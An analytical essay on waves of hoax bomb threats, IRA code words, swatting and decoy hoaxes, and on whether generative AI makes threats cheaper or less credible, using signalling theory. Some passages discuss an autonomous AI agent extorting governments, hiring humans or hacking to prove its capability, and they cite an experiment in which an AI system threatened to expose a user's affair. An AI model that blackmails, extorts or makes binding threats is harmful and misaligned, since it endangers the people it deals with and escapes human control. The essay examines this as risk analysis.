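In October 2024 a wave of threats hit Indian airlines, mostly through social media. The Tribune counted more than 510 threatened flights in two weeks. Singapore sent two fighter jets to escort an Air India Express plane, and a flight from Delhi to Chicago landed in Canada, according to the BBC's *Hoax bomb threats spark panic for Indian airlines*. Police in Nagpur said one man's threats since 2022 had cost the airlines more than 600 crore rupees, about $70 million (The Hitavada, *HOAX BOMB THREATS Airlines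 sustain over Rs 600 cr loss*, 2024). That may be the airlines' total loss from all hoax threats, but one man is unlikely to have caused all of it, since police arrested 13 people in 2024 alone.

Schools in central Europe had a similar experience that September. Someone emailed bomb threats to 600 Czech schools on a Tuesday and 400 more the next day, according to Pohanka, in *Czech police investigate multiple leads in school bomb threats*. Other threats went to Slovakia and Latvia, for a total of thousands. Ten months later, police found one alleged sender in Dnipro, Ukraine, as Eurojust reported in *Alleged perpetrator of sending thousands of threatening emails to schools* (2025). They released him pending further steps. Czech intelligence believes a person from Russia probably financed him, according to TASR's *Activities of Detainee Engaged in School Threats Probably Financed from Russia*.

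None of these accounts mentions generative AI. It was available by 2024, so a hoaxer could have used it unnoticed, but the region had seen large waves of threats before. CEPA, a think tank, reports 1,100 threats in Ukraine in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

### Do mass messages give themselves away?

Assessors recognised the bulk threats much faster than they could have checked each one. On the night of 21 October 2024, one X account posted bomb threats against 30 Indian flights in 56 minutes, ten for each of three airlines. Committees met at seven airports and judged all 30 to be hoaxes that night, according to The Week's *BTAC protocols tweaked in wake of hoax bomb flurry to airlines* (2024). One person could hardly have put bombs on 30 aircraft, and a person who had would be unlikely to announce it in a rapid series of posts.

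The committees could do this because officials had just changed the rules. Until then, a threat that named a flight number counted as "specific", and the flight could be diverted, searched and parked in an isolated bay. Flight numbers are public, so hoaxers could make a threat look serious and set off a very expensive response by copying one from a timetable.

Recognising a hoax doesn't always prevent disruption. On the first day of the September wave, Czech police said they had no specific information that anyone was in danger, and they ordered no evacuations. Some head teachers closed their schools anyway, and others moved lessons to the playground. Slovak authorities advised about 270 schools to suspend classes, according to Expats.cz's *Bomb threat sent to hundreds of Czech schools; some evacuating as precaution* (2024).

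The two countries faced much the same threat, at the same cost to the sender, but their governments gave different advice. How much a hoax disrupts depends heavily on the recipients' rules and how easily they are alarmed. Telex's *Tracing the bomb threats in Hungarian schools* (2025) describes how Hungary faced threats again in January 2025, when 292 schools and other institutions received them on one day and pupils across the country had to leave their classrooms.

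### What makes a flood rise and fall

The cost of making a threat can't explain the changes in hoax threats to Indian airlines, because posting one online was free throughout the period. *Threats to Airlines* (2025), from India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, records 4 hoax threats in 2020, 2 in 2021, 13 in 2022, 71 in 2023 and 728 in 2024, then 15 in the first two months of 2025, a rate close to that of 2023. The rise coincided with the spread of chatbots, but chatbots were still available in early 2025, after the number of threats had fallen.

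Police reported varied and rather petty motives. They said the man in Nagpur wanted publicity for a book he had written about terrorism. A 17-year-old detained by Mumbai police was trying to implicate someone in a business dispute, according to ABC News' *India bringing in a new law*. Making writing easier does not make either motive more common.

It is less clear whether arrests ended the hoaxes. Around the same time, officials suspended accounts, sped up the assessment committees and stopped treating every mention of a flight number as a sign that a threat was serious. Any of these changes might have made hoaxing less rewarding, and the craze might also have faded on its own.

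Filion's case is poor evidence for deterrence. After Vice published its article in April 2023, he announced a break of at least a month, but in May he threatened a religious institution in Florida. The FBI questioned him that July and he carried on, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *Serial “swatter” behind 375 violent hoaxes targeted his own home*. He stopped when police arrested him. He was 16 when he made most of the calls, according to the Justice Department's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls*, and teenagers tend not to think carefully about prison.

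Courts may also unintentionally weaken deterrence. Kadar was sentenced to ten years for about 2,000 threats, or less than two days per threat, and Filion to four years for 375 calls, or about four days per call. A single call can carry up to five years. Someone who has already made 300 calls therefore adds little to his likely sentence by making another, though he gives the police another chance to trace him. The effort of making the call may then be his main deterrent, and AI reduces that effort.

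### Terrorists and new technology

The sceptic's argument also applies to terrorism in general. Terrorists have tended to use whatever is cheap, dependable and easy to get. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed bombs with a small Swiss device made to remind motorists that their parking was about to run out. In the years after President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might attack with a few keystrokes, attackers mostly used knives and vehicles. No one has yet confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

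On this view, generative AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets but gives terrorists little they didn't already have. Preparing for an imagined AI catastrophe also leaves officials with less money and attention for the attacks that people carry out.

This argument is persuasive about weapons but less so about hoaxes, because terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from nineteenth-century newspapers to livestreaming. If they adopt AI early for anything, it will probably be for messages, and a hoax threat is only a message, so they wouldn't need a working weapon to send one.

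### What AI could still change

People who expect AI to matter reply that sceptics focus too narrowly on the price of a message. Prasad (2024), in *Swatting*, mentions that AI gives extremists grammatical text in many languages. This helps foreign hoaxers, though perhaps less than it seems. The Czech threats of 2024 emptied schools even though, according to CEPA, they read as if a Russian or Ukrainian speaker had written them and run them through a translation program. The clumsy Czech mainly gave investigators a clue that a hoaxer with a good language model would no longer leave.

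If AI had varied the wording, the Indian and European floods would have been somewhat harder to recognise, but assessors also had other evidence. Talos linked the 2018 bomb emails to the sextortion gang through the servers that had sent them. Indian officials noticed accounts that were only hours or days old. If 600 schools in a small country report bomb threats on one morning, the police will suspect a hoax even if every email is unique. A hoaxer who wants each threat to look isolated has to spread them out, so they no longer arrive as a flood.

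I think the sceptic's argument is weaker for phone calls. Assessors could dismiss bulk email as a group, even when it reached a thousand schools in two days. Kadar's and Filion's calls drew separate police responses, but each boy could make only a limited number. A voice model that answers a dispatcher's questions without a human operator would combine the reach of email with the urgency of a call. No one has documented a campaign of this kind. Most centres in the 2026 survey of dispatchers had dealt with only a handful of swatting calls in a year, and judging by Filion's record, one person could add many more if he no longer had to make each call himself.

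The sceptic's calculation includes the penalty for sending a hoax, but an autonomous AI agent can't go to prison. If it sent threats without being told to, there would be no one to punish. A person who told it to send them could still fear arrest, and using AI might make arrest more likely. A company that runs a model can record what its customers ask for, and may refuse their requests or report them. A hoaxer can avoid this by running an openly available model on his own computer, but he still needs a phone service or email account to reach his victims, which investigators can try to trace.

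## The view that cheap threats will stop being believed

Threats sent in bulk work only if somebody takes them seriously. On one view, police and officials will stop doing so once anyone can produce a frightening letter with a photograph of the bomb. Such a letter would be almost no evidence of a real bomb, and people who received enough of them would learn to set them aside. Those who expect AI to overwhelm threat assessment assume instead that police and officials will go on treating every threat as possibly real, however many arrive. If threats were no longer believed, extortionists would lose their leverage, and so would a bomber who phoned ahead because he wanted the building empty.

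This view rests on signalling theory, the branch of game theory about when one party can learn from what another says or does. Its classic texts are about wages, job applicants and war, but they explain fairly precisely what a hoaxer can and can't fake.

### Why a threat needs more than words

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people often threaten to do things they would rather not do. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents in wages. If the employer refuses to pay, the threat has failed and the union has no further reason to strike. The employer can work this out in advance, so the threat won't work unless the union can "rearrange or display" its incentives to show that it would strike anyway, which it might do by staking its reputation on striking. A threatener can also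 make himself unable to stop, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer brake, so that the other driver has to yield.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) sorted such moves into two kinds. A government sinks costs when it spends money before anything has happened, for instance by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public threat that voters will punish it for abandoning. Slantchev replied that military moves usually do both.

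The writer of an anonymous letter has spent nothing, and if he backs down, nobody will know it was him. Everyone knows that Schelling's union can strike, and the only doubt is whether it will. But the recipient of a bomb threat also doesn't know whether the sender has a bomb, so the sender has to prove both that he could carry out the threat and that he would.

### When a bluffer can copy the signal

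*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when a signal can tell two kinds of people apart. In its example, an employer can't see which applicants are worth 1 to the firm and which are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The more productive applicants get the education because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the less productive would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain and so go without. The employer is therefore right to infer productivity from education.

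If the requirement drops to 0.8 units, everybody meets it and the employer learns nothing from it. The signal works only while the requirement is too high to be worth meeting for the people it is meant to screen out.

The same condition applies to threats. Let *V* be what the sender gains if the recipient believes him. A sign separates real threateners from bluffers if gaining *V* makes the sign worth producing for the real ones but not for the bluffers. A detailed letter may once have met that condition, but now a language model can supply the detail. A vial of nerve agent still meets it, because someone who has made nerve agent can spare a little, while a bluffer would have to make some first.

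Messages that are free to send can still be informative if the two sides want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and can say anything he likes. He reveals only the range in which his information lies, as when a seller admits that a car is "fairly old" without giving its age. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if his interests are identical to the receiver's, but his message conveys nothing if their interests are completely opposed.

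An extortionist and his victim are close to that second extreme. When a bomber and a police officer both want a shop empty, though, a plain phone call between them could be perfectly informative. But the officer doesn't know who is calling. A prankster can say the same words, and the more pranksters there are, the less reason the officer has to believe the call.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a scale and models in which a sender can withhold evidence but can't fake it at the other. Photographs and recordings used to be near the second end, but AI image and voice generators have moved them a long way towards cheap talk.

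### How many hoaxes it takes

Suppose that one real threat and 100 hoaxes arrive in a year, and that they all look alike. Each then has a 1 in 101 chance of being real, or about 1 per cent. If a full response costs $1 million and would avert $10 billion of harm when the threat is real, the average response averts about $99 million of harm, or about 99 times its cost.

With 10,000 hoaxes, the chance that a given threat is real falls to about 0.01 per cent, and the average response averts about $1 million of harm, which is about what it costs. With more hoaxes than that, an official who cared only about these sums would stop responding.

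Now suppose that assessors find a sign that appears in 90 per cent of real threats and only 0.1 per cent of hoaxes. If *N* is the number of hoaxes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a threat with the sign is real:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.001 × *N*).

| | 100 hoaxes | 10,000 hoaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being real, sign unknown | 1% | 0.01% |
| Harm averted per response | $99 million | $1 million |
| Chance of being real, sign present | 90% | 8.3% |
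| Harm averted per response | $9 billion | $826 million |
| Chance of being real, sign absent | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Harm averted per response | $10 million | $100,000 |

A threat that lacks the sign is still worth a full response when there are 100 hoaxes, but not when there are 10,000. Officials would then respond to the 11 or so threats that show the sign and ignore about 9,990, which would save them nearly $10 billion. So a good sign makes many hoaxes manageable, but officials would miss one real threat in ten. With 100 hoaxes they would miss none, because they would respond to every threat.

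The sign is useful only while hoaxers can't copy it. If AI let them include it in 90 per cent of hoaxes, the chance that a threat with the sign is real would fall back to 0.01 per cent.

A government's threshold may be lower than the one calculated above. Brown (2015), in *The Bomber Who Calls Ahead*, studied groups that warned the authorities before their bombs went off. In his model, officials still compare the cost of responding with the loss it would prevent, but that loss includes the political damage from having ignored a true warning. If ministers feared the blame as much as the $10 billion of harm, they would keep responding until only 1 threat in 20,000 was real.

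Responses also vary in size. A check that costs $1,000 and would reliably expose a real $10 billion threat is worth making even when the chance that the threat is real is 1 in 10 million. Former officers of the Royal Ulster Constabulary, then Northern Ireland's police, told Brown that they had felt bound to look into every warning but gave "childish" ones only a cursory check. People who have stopped believing threats may therefore keep making small checks for a very long time.

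### Investigating a threat and paying a demand

A threat can be too unlikely to justify giving in to it but still be worth checking. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being carried out and would cause $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $1 million. Paying a $50 million demand would then not be worthwhile, even if payment were certain to prevent the harm. Investigators could still reasonably spend some money finding out more, which would not benefit the extortionist and would raise the risk of arrest.

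The calculation is less reassuring when the sign is present. Suppose eleven senders each demand $50 million and paying would halve the chance that the real one attacks. Paying them all would cost about $550 million and avert $4.5 billion of expected harm, so on these figures it would be worth doing once. But ten of the eleven payments would go to hoaxers, and by the following year many more people would have learned to fake the sign. A government that can investigate first for $1 million has a much better option than paying.

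An AI agent that negotiates for someone might be easier to exploit. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a test prompt that tells a language model to ignore threats that aren't credible and always give in to highly effective ones. The prompt is part of an experiment, not a proposed policy. If people deployed agents with that rule, they would reward whoever was best at looking credible.

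Some hoaxers want disruption rather than payment. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, nicknamed its hoax warnings "the 10p", after the price of a call from a phone box. One threat against London's railway stations in December 1991, backed by a single small bomb, stranded 450,000 commuters and cost £50 million, according to Brown. The IRA only needed people to respond to its threats. If recipients believe threats less but check them just as thoroughly, extortionists will lose their income, but saboteurs will still cause the same disruption.

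### The IRA's code words

The IRA also made real bomb threats that it wanted people to believe. In June 1996 it parked a truck with a 3,300-pound bomb in the centre of Manchester and telephoned warnings that said where it was and roughly when it would explode. Police had about 90 minutes to clear an area where at least 75,000 people were shopping. The explosion did about £1 billion of damage and killed nobody. Former IRA members told Brown that they gave warnings because killing civilians reduced support for the group, and because an evacuation added to the government's losses.

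To get that result, the IRA had to set its warnings apart from bomb hoaxes, which averaged about 20 a day in Belfast in 1971. It began to put code words in its warnings in the early 1970s because police couldn't tell which threats were serious, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IRA Code Words Spell Real Threat*. Police came to accept a code word after somebody used it in a warning and an explosion followed, rather than by meeting with the IRA to agree on one.

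In 1966 another armed group, the Protestant Ulster Volunteer Force, established a code word when it told a Belfast newspaper that it had killed a man named John Scullion, and signed the statement "Captain William Johnson". The police had thought that Scullion fell over while drunk. According to Hamill (2024), in *The Code Word Conundrum in the Northern Ireland Conflict*, they exhumed his body and found a gunshot wound. The group had proved its identity by revealing something that the police could check and a hoaxer wouldn't have known.

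A code word showed who was calling, but not whether the caller was telling the truth. A senior London police officer said callers had used one code on 61 occasions. Bombs exploded on 22 of them, and the police made bombs safe on two. The other 37 were hoaxes by the IRA itself.

Even so, 24 real bombs in 61 calls is a far higher rate than police were used to. In 1991 and 1992, the British Transport Police received about 4,000 warnings and closed a station or line 72 times. They found a bomb on 25 of those occasions, so if the other warnings were all false, about 0.6 per cent were real. With the code, the share was 39 per cent, which means the odds that a warning was real were about 100 times higher. This comparison is rough because the two sets of calls are different and may overlap. The transport police let trains run after 98 per cent of warnings, so they had in effect stopped believing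 most threats three decades before anyone could generate one with AI.

How much the code words contributed to those decisions is less clear. Police officers told both Hamill and Brown that they took every warning seriously, with or without a code, and that no station kept a list of valid words. But some also said that a code added urgency or led them to search for longer. Former intelligence officers told Brown that the code was also a way for IRA leaders to show the British government that they controlled the bombers, and could therefore stop them if negotiations went well. Most ordinary police and IRA members seem not to have known about this purpose.

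Pranksters also learned to give code words. From 1973 the London police received up to 200 hoax calls on some days, at least 50 of them with an alleged code word. An army bomb disposal officer recalled having no way to tell the real codes from the invented ones. A newspaper once printed a genuine code, and London Underground staff who had learned code words from calls to their own office encouraged people to use them in hoax threats.

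### Which proofs AI can copy

Bombers also used methods other than code words to make their warnings stand out. The IRA rang two or three organisations about the same bomb, because a drunk or a student who wanted a day off was unlikely to go to that much trouble. The Basque separatist group ETA did the same, and also played its warnings in a distorted woman's voice that newsrooms came to recognise.

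An AI caller could defeat both of these methods, because it can ring ten organisations as easily as one and could probably imitate ETA's voice from a single recording. A code word is secret, and AI doesn't make it any easier to guess. A sender today could also attach a digital signature to every message. Other people could check the signature but not forge it, which would solve the problem of the leaked code word. But a signature only shows that messages came from the same sender, so the sender would still have to do something convincing at least once.

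Personal trust also worked, though slowly. In February 1996 a man telephoned the Irish broadcaster RTE with a coded statement that the IRA's ceasefire was over. The signature looked odd to the staff, so they left the statement out of the 6.01 news. The man rang back to ask why, then contacted a reporter, Charlie Bird, who knew him as a reliable source. RTE broadcast the statement at 6.58, according to The Irish Times' *IRA call for Charlie Bird signalled end of ceasefire*, and the bomb at Canary Wharf in London exploded at 7.01. The IRA had given a separate bomb warning about an hour and a half before the explosion. RTE's caution was sensible, but it nearly made the broadcast useless. A newsroom that also had to consider cloned voices would need to be even more cautious.

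### Can hoaxes make real threateners more honest?

Brown concludes from his model that a flood of pranks may lead an armed group to stop sending hoaxes of its own, and so make its warnings easier to believe.

In this argument, a group that isn't attacking can phone in a false warning and force an evacuation that costs the government *G*. The group counts *G* as a gain but loses *Y* in credibility. If there is a chance *ω* that a prankster will cause the same evacuation anyway, the group's own hoax gains it only (1 − *ω*) × *G*, so it stays honest if *Y* is larger than that.

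For example, suppose *G* is 10, *Y* is 4, and the group attacks on 1 per cent of days. If the chance of a prank is 20 per cent, a hoax gains the group 8 and loses it 4, so the group sends one whenever it isn't attacking. Police hear a warning every day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being true. If the chance of a prank rises to 70 per cent, a hoax gains the group only 3, which is less than it loses, so it sends a warning only when it has planted a bomb. A warning now has a 1.4 per cent chance of being true, so the increase in pranks has made warnings slightly more informative.

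The gain is small and depends on the group having been dishonest to begin with. If the group had been truthful, the same rise in pranks would have cut the chance from 4.8 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

Brown reports that laboratory experiments had failed to find this effect and offers his interviews as the first real support for it, but they seem to support a narrower claim. Pranks did push both the IRA and ETA to distinguish their warnings from fake ones. But the IRA, which faced a huge number of pranks, still used hoaxes to shut down much of England's transport in 1997. ETA sent misleading warnings to lure police into ambushes but, according to both its own representative and Spanish counterterrorism officers, never a pure hoax. Brown attributes this difference to how much each group stood to lose by lying. A one-off extortionist has no credibility to lose, so a large number of AI hoaxes gives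 him no reason to be honest.

### What an AI agent could prove

An autonomous AI agent that tried to extort a government would start with no reputation and no laboratory. Describing a pathogen or a bomb in correct technical detail would show only that it knew the subject. Its best evidence would come from hacking. It could quote from stolen files, or announce when a system would fail and then make it fail at that time. Either would be strong evidence that it could do more hacking, but little evidence that it had a pathogen or a bomb.

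*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent with a credit card and an account on a labour-hire platform can pay humans to do things for it. It might back up a threat by paying someone to make a dangerous substance and post a sample to the authorities. But the hired person could refuse or go to the police, and the payments would leave a trail. The sample would also prove only that the extortionist had that sample, not that they had more of the substance or any means of spreading it.

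*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. The system could prove it had the secret by stating it, and could carry out the threat with one message and no laboratory. This makes blackmailing individuals a much more natural crime for an AI agent than threatening a city, so the experiment is poor evidence about whether an AI system would threaten mass killing without being told to. The other cases listed alongside it involve chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves or their parents, which isn't extortion.

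AI agents might have an advantage in showing that they *would* carry out a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that people may want AI agents to be able to make binding promises, so that others can trust them to cooperate, and that an agent with this ability could also make binding threats. Such commitments may be believable only if no human can cancel them, which gives people a reason to hand over control.

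Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested a version of this view on British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help, and found an explicit nuclear threat more believable than a vague one. A machine set to launch nuclear weapons automatically would do so even if the war would be ruinous, unless it was programmed not to. There was some evidence, which varied between the samples, that participants took the threat more seriously if the launch would be automatic.

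But everyone in that scenario knew that Russia had the weapons. Automation removes doubt about whether a threatener will act, while the doubt about an unknown AI agent is mostly about whether it can. Even its resolve would be hard to demonstrate. Schelling's driver has to let the other driver see that he can't stop. An agent that announces it has locked itself into an attack is making another unsupported claim, unless its victims can check that it can't back out.

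### What disbelief would do

The hopeful view is that disbelief protects people. Schelling thought that a target's best defence might be "genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief", because there is no point in threatening someone who won't respond. The spammers who sent bomb threats in 2018 gave up within a day or so when hardly anyone paid. In April 1997, 70,000 people were evacuated from the Grand National horse race after coded IRA warnings. When the IRA sent more coded warnings two days later, the organisers ran the race anyway, with the prime minister in attendance, and there was no bomb.

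Schelling said this holds only if the target shows disbelief before the threatener commits himself, since "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" once a committed threat arrives. A public rule against paying could discourage people who haven't yet made a threat, but it won't stop someone who has already built the bomb and can't back down. In that case, as Schelling puts it, both sides lose.

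On the other reading, disbelief is dangerous because a real threatener whom nobody believes has to prove himself. Schelling describes how he might break one large threat into several smaller ones and carry out the first few, so that people believe the rest. The IRA did something similar when, according to The Independent, it put one or two real bombs among its hoaxes so that police would take all its calls seriously. If people stop believing words and pictures, more threateners may conclude that they have to set off a bomb first.

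True warnings could also go unheeded. In 1987 ETA put a bomb in the car park of the Hipercor supermarket in Barcelona and telephoned warnings 40 minutes before it exploded. Police arrived late, searched badly and let shoppers back in. The bomb killed 21 people, and Spanish courts later held the police responsible for failing to act on the warning. ETA's claim that the police had set it a trap is self-serving, since ETA planted the bomb, but the warning was accurate and a proper response would have saved lives.

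Brown's model suggests that bombers would keep giving warnings even if nobody acted on them, because a bomber loses nothing if police ignore his warning, and he can then blame them. Northern Irish officers told Brown that IRA members had carried bombs into pubs and lunch counters and shouted a warning, but with fuses so short that only the bombers could get out in time. The group could then say it had given a warning.

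Of these two dangers, a flood of AI hoaxes seems more likely to cause real warnings to be ignored. Someone who threatens harm for money can often prove the threat is real with a stolen document or a sample, without hurting anyone, and the history of code words shows that even violent groups will work hard to establish other kinds of proof. A frightened employee or an accomplice with second thoughts, who calls once from an unknown number, has only a true account to offer and can't easily prove it.

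Recipients can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the message. Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) argues that most were frightening allusions or gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. In the early autumn of 2022, however, public and secret evidence indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Someone who had stopped paying attention to the speeches could still have noticed these preparations. But governments spend billions of dollars monitoring Russia's nuclear forces, and there is no similar monitoring of a person who has never made a threat before.

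## The view that a flood of hoaxes could hide a real attack

Most of the hoaxers and attackers described so far are different people, but an attacker could also send false threats as decoys to draw attention or responders away from a real attack. JCAT warned in 2024 that extremists' hoaxes "may divert attention". Thor Eells, who runs an American association of tactical police officers, told Fox News that officers dealing with a hoax worry that someone staged it to delay their response to a crime elsewhere. Neither gives an example of this happening. With AI, one or two people might be able to produce a flood of threats that once needed many callers.

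### What a decoy might do

A decoy could send responders to the wrong place. One call may be enough, provided that the police believe it and have too few officers to deal with both places. A misleading detail in a warning about a real bomb can have a similar effect. In March 1972, callers in Belfast named the wrong street for an IRA car bomb, and police, by their own account, moved people towards it. The bomb killed seven people. (The IRA said that the security forces had misrepresented its warnings.)

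A flood of hoaxes could also delay the assessment of a real warning, just by keeping assessors busy when it arrives. This can happen only if there is a real warning and the hoaxes arrive faster than staff can sort them. The committees that judged 30 threats to Indian flights in one night in 2024 could treat them almost as a single case, so those threats added much less to the queue than 30 unrelated ones would have.

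Over months, assessors might instead learn from hoaxes to dismiss a whole class of threat, including a real one. This would happen only if they found out each time that the threat was false and became less vigilant as a result.

Warnings about decoys tend to conflate sending police to the wrong place, which requires them to believe a hoax, with teaching them to ignore a kind of threat, which requires them to disbelieve it. Once a police force had learned to ignore bomb threats against schools, a hoaxer could no longer use one to draw its officers to a school.

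### Bloody Friday

The best historical case comes from Belfast, four months after that misdirected warning. On the afternoon of Friday 21 July 1972, after talks with the British government had failed, the IRA set off bombs all over the city, most of them in cars. *'Bloody Friday'*, Melaugh's summary for Ulster University's archive on the conflict, reports that 22 bombs killed nine people and seriously injured about 130 in 75 minutes.

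Other counts differ, partly because they cover different periods. The Northern Ireland Office's *Bloody Friday* (1972), a government news-sheet, lists 19 explosions between 2.10 and 3.15. It also includes a speech in which William Whitelaw, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, said there were 27 explosions in Belfast that day. Paper Trail's *Bloody Friday* (2022), an account by a charity that finds archive documents for victims' families, reports that 12 of the explosions happened within 20 minutes.

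Callers also reported bombs that didn't exist. The Irish Times' *Horror of North's worst day of bomb devastation will never be forgotten* attributes these hoaxes to the IRA. Melaugh notes that many people believe the callers meant to make the security forces less effective against the real bombs. Neither offers direct evidence of that intention, such as an order or a bomber's admission.

The IRA blamed the deaths on the security forces. In a statement reproduced in Melaugh's *Irish Republican Army (IRA) Statement, 21 July 1972*, it claimed to have given the bombs' locations "at least 30 minutes to one hour before each explosion". It said it had told the press, the Samaritans (a helpline charity) and the Public Protection Agency, a government office that took reports of intimidation. The Royal Ulster Constabulary replied that the many hoax warnings had caused confusion. Whitelaw told Parliament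 that nobody had given adequate warnings.

British Army logs, which Paper Trail obtained through freedom of information requests, contain warnings for both of the bombs that killed people and for a third that maimed several.

| Site | Warning logged | Explosion, according to Paper Trail | Notice | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavehill Road | 2.06 | about 3.15 | about 69 minutes | 3 |
| Limestone Road | 2.06 | 2.40 to 2.50 | 34 to 44 minutes | 0 |
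| Oxford Street bus station | 2.25 to 2.30 | 3.02 | 32 to 37 minutes | 6 |

The warning about Cavehill Road gave the car's colour, make and registration number. The army logged it four minutes before the first explosion in the government's timetable, so the bombing had not yet thrown the city into chaos. Paper Trail found no record that soldiers or police then tried to clear the shops, but some of the army's files are redacted or missing, so they may have tried. Stephen Parker, who was 14, died trying to clear the shops himself. An official review decades later still listed this as a bomb without a warning.

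The army did respond at Oxford Street, and two soldiers were among the dead. A soldier from the patrol recalled that the order came only at 2.40, at least ten minutes after the warning. How much that delay mattered is unclear, because accounts disagree about when the bomb exploded. The government's timetable puts the explosion at 2.48, while Melaugh's *'Bloody Friday', Belfast Friday 21 July 1972* puts it at 3.10. The army therefore had between 18 and 45 minutes after the warning.

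Real warnings did arrive and people still died, but it is much harder to show that hoaxes were the reason. The Irish Examiner's *Bomb blitz kills nine people, terrorises city* quotes a police officer who said that at one stage they were handling 21 bomb scares, of which 20 turned out to be real. If that is right, only one was a hoax, and the police would have been nearly as stretched without it.

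The officer may have been speaking imprecisely. According to the same article, the security forces said hoax calls had overwhelmed them, and nobody seems to have published a count of the hoaxes. But about 20 real bombs in little more than an hour would have overloaded most police forces even without hoaxes.

The IRA's aims don't settle the question either. It said it had not set out to kill civilians. If that was true, it had a reason to keep its real warnings clear. But it also wanted to wreck the city's commercial centre, and hoaxes would have left the army less time to find the bombs and make them safe.

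### False reports before a robbery

Bank robbers provide clearer cases, two of which ended in prison sentences. In July 2014, Devin Haywood told a television station in Lafayette, Louisiana, that there were bombs in a park and on a university campus. While police investigated, he approached two bank employees arriving for work and appeared to be carrying a gun. They ran back to their cars and left, so the robbery failed even though the threat had occupied the police. Haywood was sentenced to ten years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Louisiana, *Lafayette man sentenced to 10 years in prison for bomb threat*, 2016).

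Clifton Brinkmeyer robbed a bank in Iowa City in January 2016, shortly after falsely reporting an explosive at a high school. He admitted in court to making the call to distract the police, according to The Gazette, a local newspaper. The judge gave him two years for the robbery and five for the threat, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

Other cases are less certain. In 2019 a man in a rubber mask left a note at a Pennsylvania restaurant that threatened two high schools. Police told local reporters Napsha and Peirce (2019) that he had planned to rob a bank and that an officer had stopped his car on the way there. After a 2012 robbery in Chino, California, investigators thought an earlier phone call was probably a distraction and warned other police forces of a possible new trend, according to Police Magazine's *Calif. Police Warn of Distraction Calls Before Crimes* (2012).

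In one widely reported case, the FBI alleged that William Minore had robbed banks in Michigan after reporting a school shooting and other emergencies that never happened (CBS News, *Man Used Fake School Shooting As Diversion To Rob Bank, FBI Says*). A judge later dismissed those charges, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan man sentenced to time served in stun gun case* (2018), which covers a separate prosecution.

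In each of these cases, the robber or suspect relied on one or two false reports, not a flood, and needed no special technology to make them. If a single believable call can already draw police away, AI adds fairly little to this kind of decoy. It could add much more to an attempt to overload police with reports to assess, but these cases don't show whether it would.

### Junk traffic as cover

A denial-of-service attack is a closer parallel to a flood of hoaxes. Criminals send a website so much junk traffic that it stops working. The staff who have to restore it may be the same people who would otherwise notice an intruder or a fraudulent payment.

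KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2013 that thieves had taken more than $900,000 from a California construction company's bank account on Christmas Eve 2012, and that a denial-of-service attack had hit the bank's website at about the same time. The timing makes it plausible that the attack was a decoy but doesn't prove it, because a separate campaign was disrupting the websites of many American banks that winter.

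The parallel with hoax threats is also imperfect, because software can discard much junk traffic without anyone looking at it, but police can't dismiss bomb reports that way.

### How often attackers have used decoys

Nicole Tishler, writing in Perspectives on Terrorism (2018), lists several reasons a terrorist group might send hoaxes. One is to create "noise" that drowns out a real attack. Others are to save money, waste the authorities' resources, rehearse an attack, or frighten people without hurting them. In her sample of 81 groups with some interest in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 23 had used a hoax at least once.

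Tishler could not tell from these data why any group had done so. The patterns suggested to her that hoaxes often come from individual members acting for their own reasons, without an overall strategy. Hierarchical groups tended not to hoax, although structure alone never predicted what a group would do. This counts somewhat against the decoy theory, because timing a set of hoaxes to fit an attack takes organisation, and the better organised groups, with the obvious exception of the IRA, generally didn't use hoaxes.

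In *Empty Threats*, Mahoney (2020) studied bluffs by Boko Haram, the Pakistani group Jamaat-ul-Ahrar and the Real IRA. The motives he highlights are outdoing rival factions, spoiling peace settlements and intimidating civilians. These all depend on the public noticing the threat and don't require a simultaneous attack.

The documented record of decoys is therefore short. Two robbers went to prison for crimes in which they had used a decoy, and police suspected decoys in Pennsylvania and Chino. The case for a decoy in the Californian bank theft rests on timing. Bloody Friday is the only one of these cases in which many hoaxes accompanied a mass-casualty attack, and it is still disputed whether anyone meant them as decoys. No one has yet documented a flood of AI-generated hoaxes that hid a real attack.

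The true number of decoys is probably higher, by an unknown amount. A successful decoy may look like an unrelated prank unless police catch the attacker and connect the hoax to the attack. International databases also miss many hoaxes. Tishler found that a Canadian database contained between 2.5 and 12.9 times as many hoaxes in Canada as the international ones did for the same years.

### Would a flood help an attacker?

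If most people who plan mass killings don't warn the authorities, then in most cases there is no warning from the attacker for a flood of hoaxes to hide. The hoaxes might still hide a report from a relative or friend who has noticed something. Once an attack begins, witnesses' calls to the emergency line also have to compete with any hoaxes coming in.

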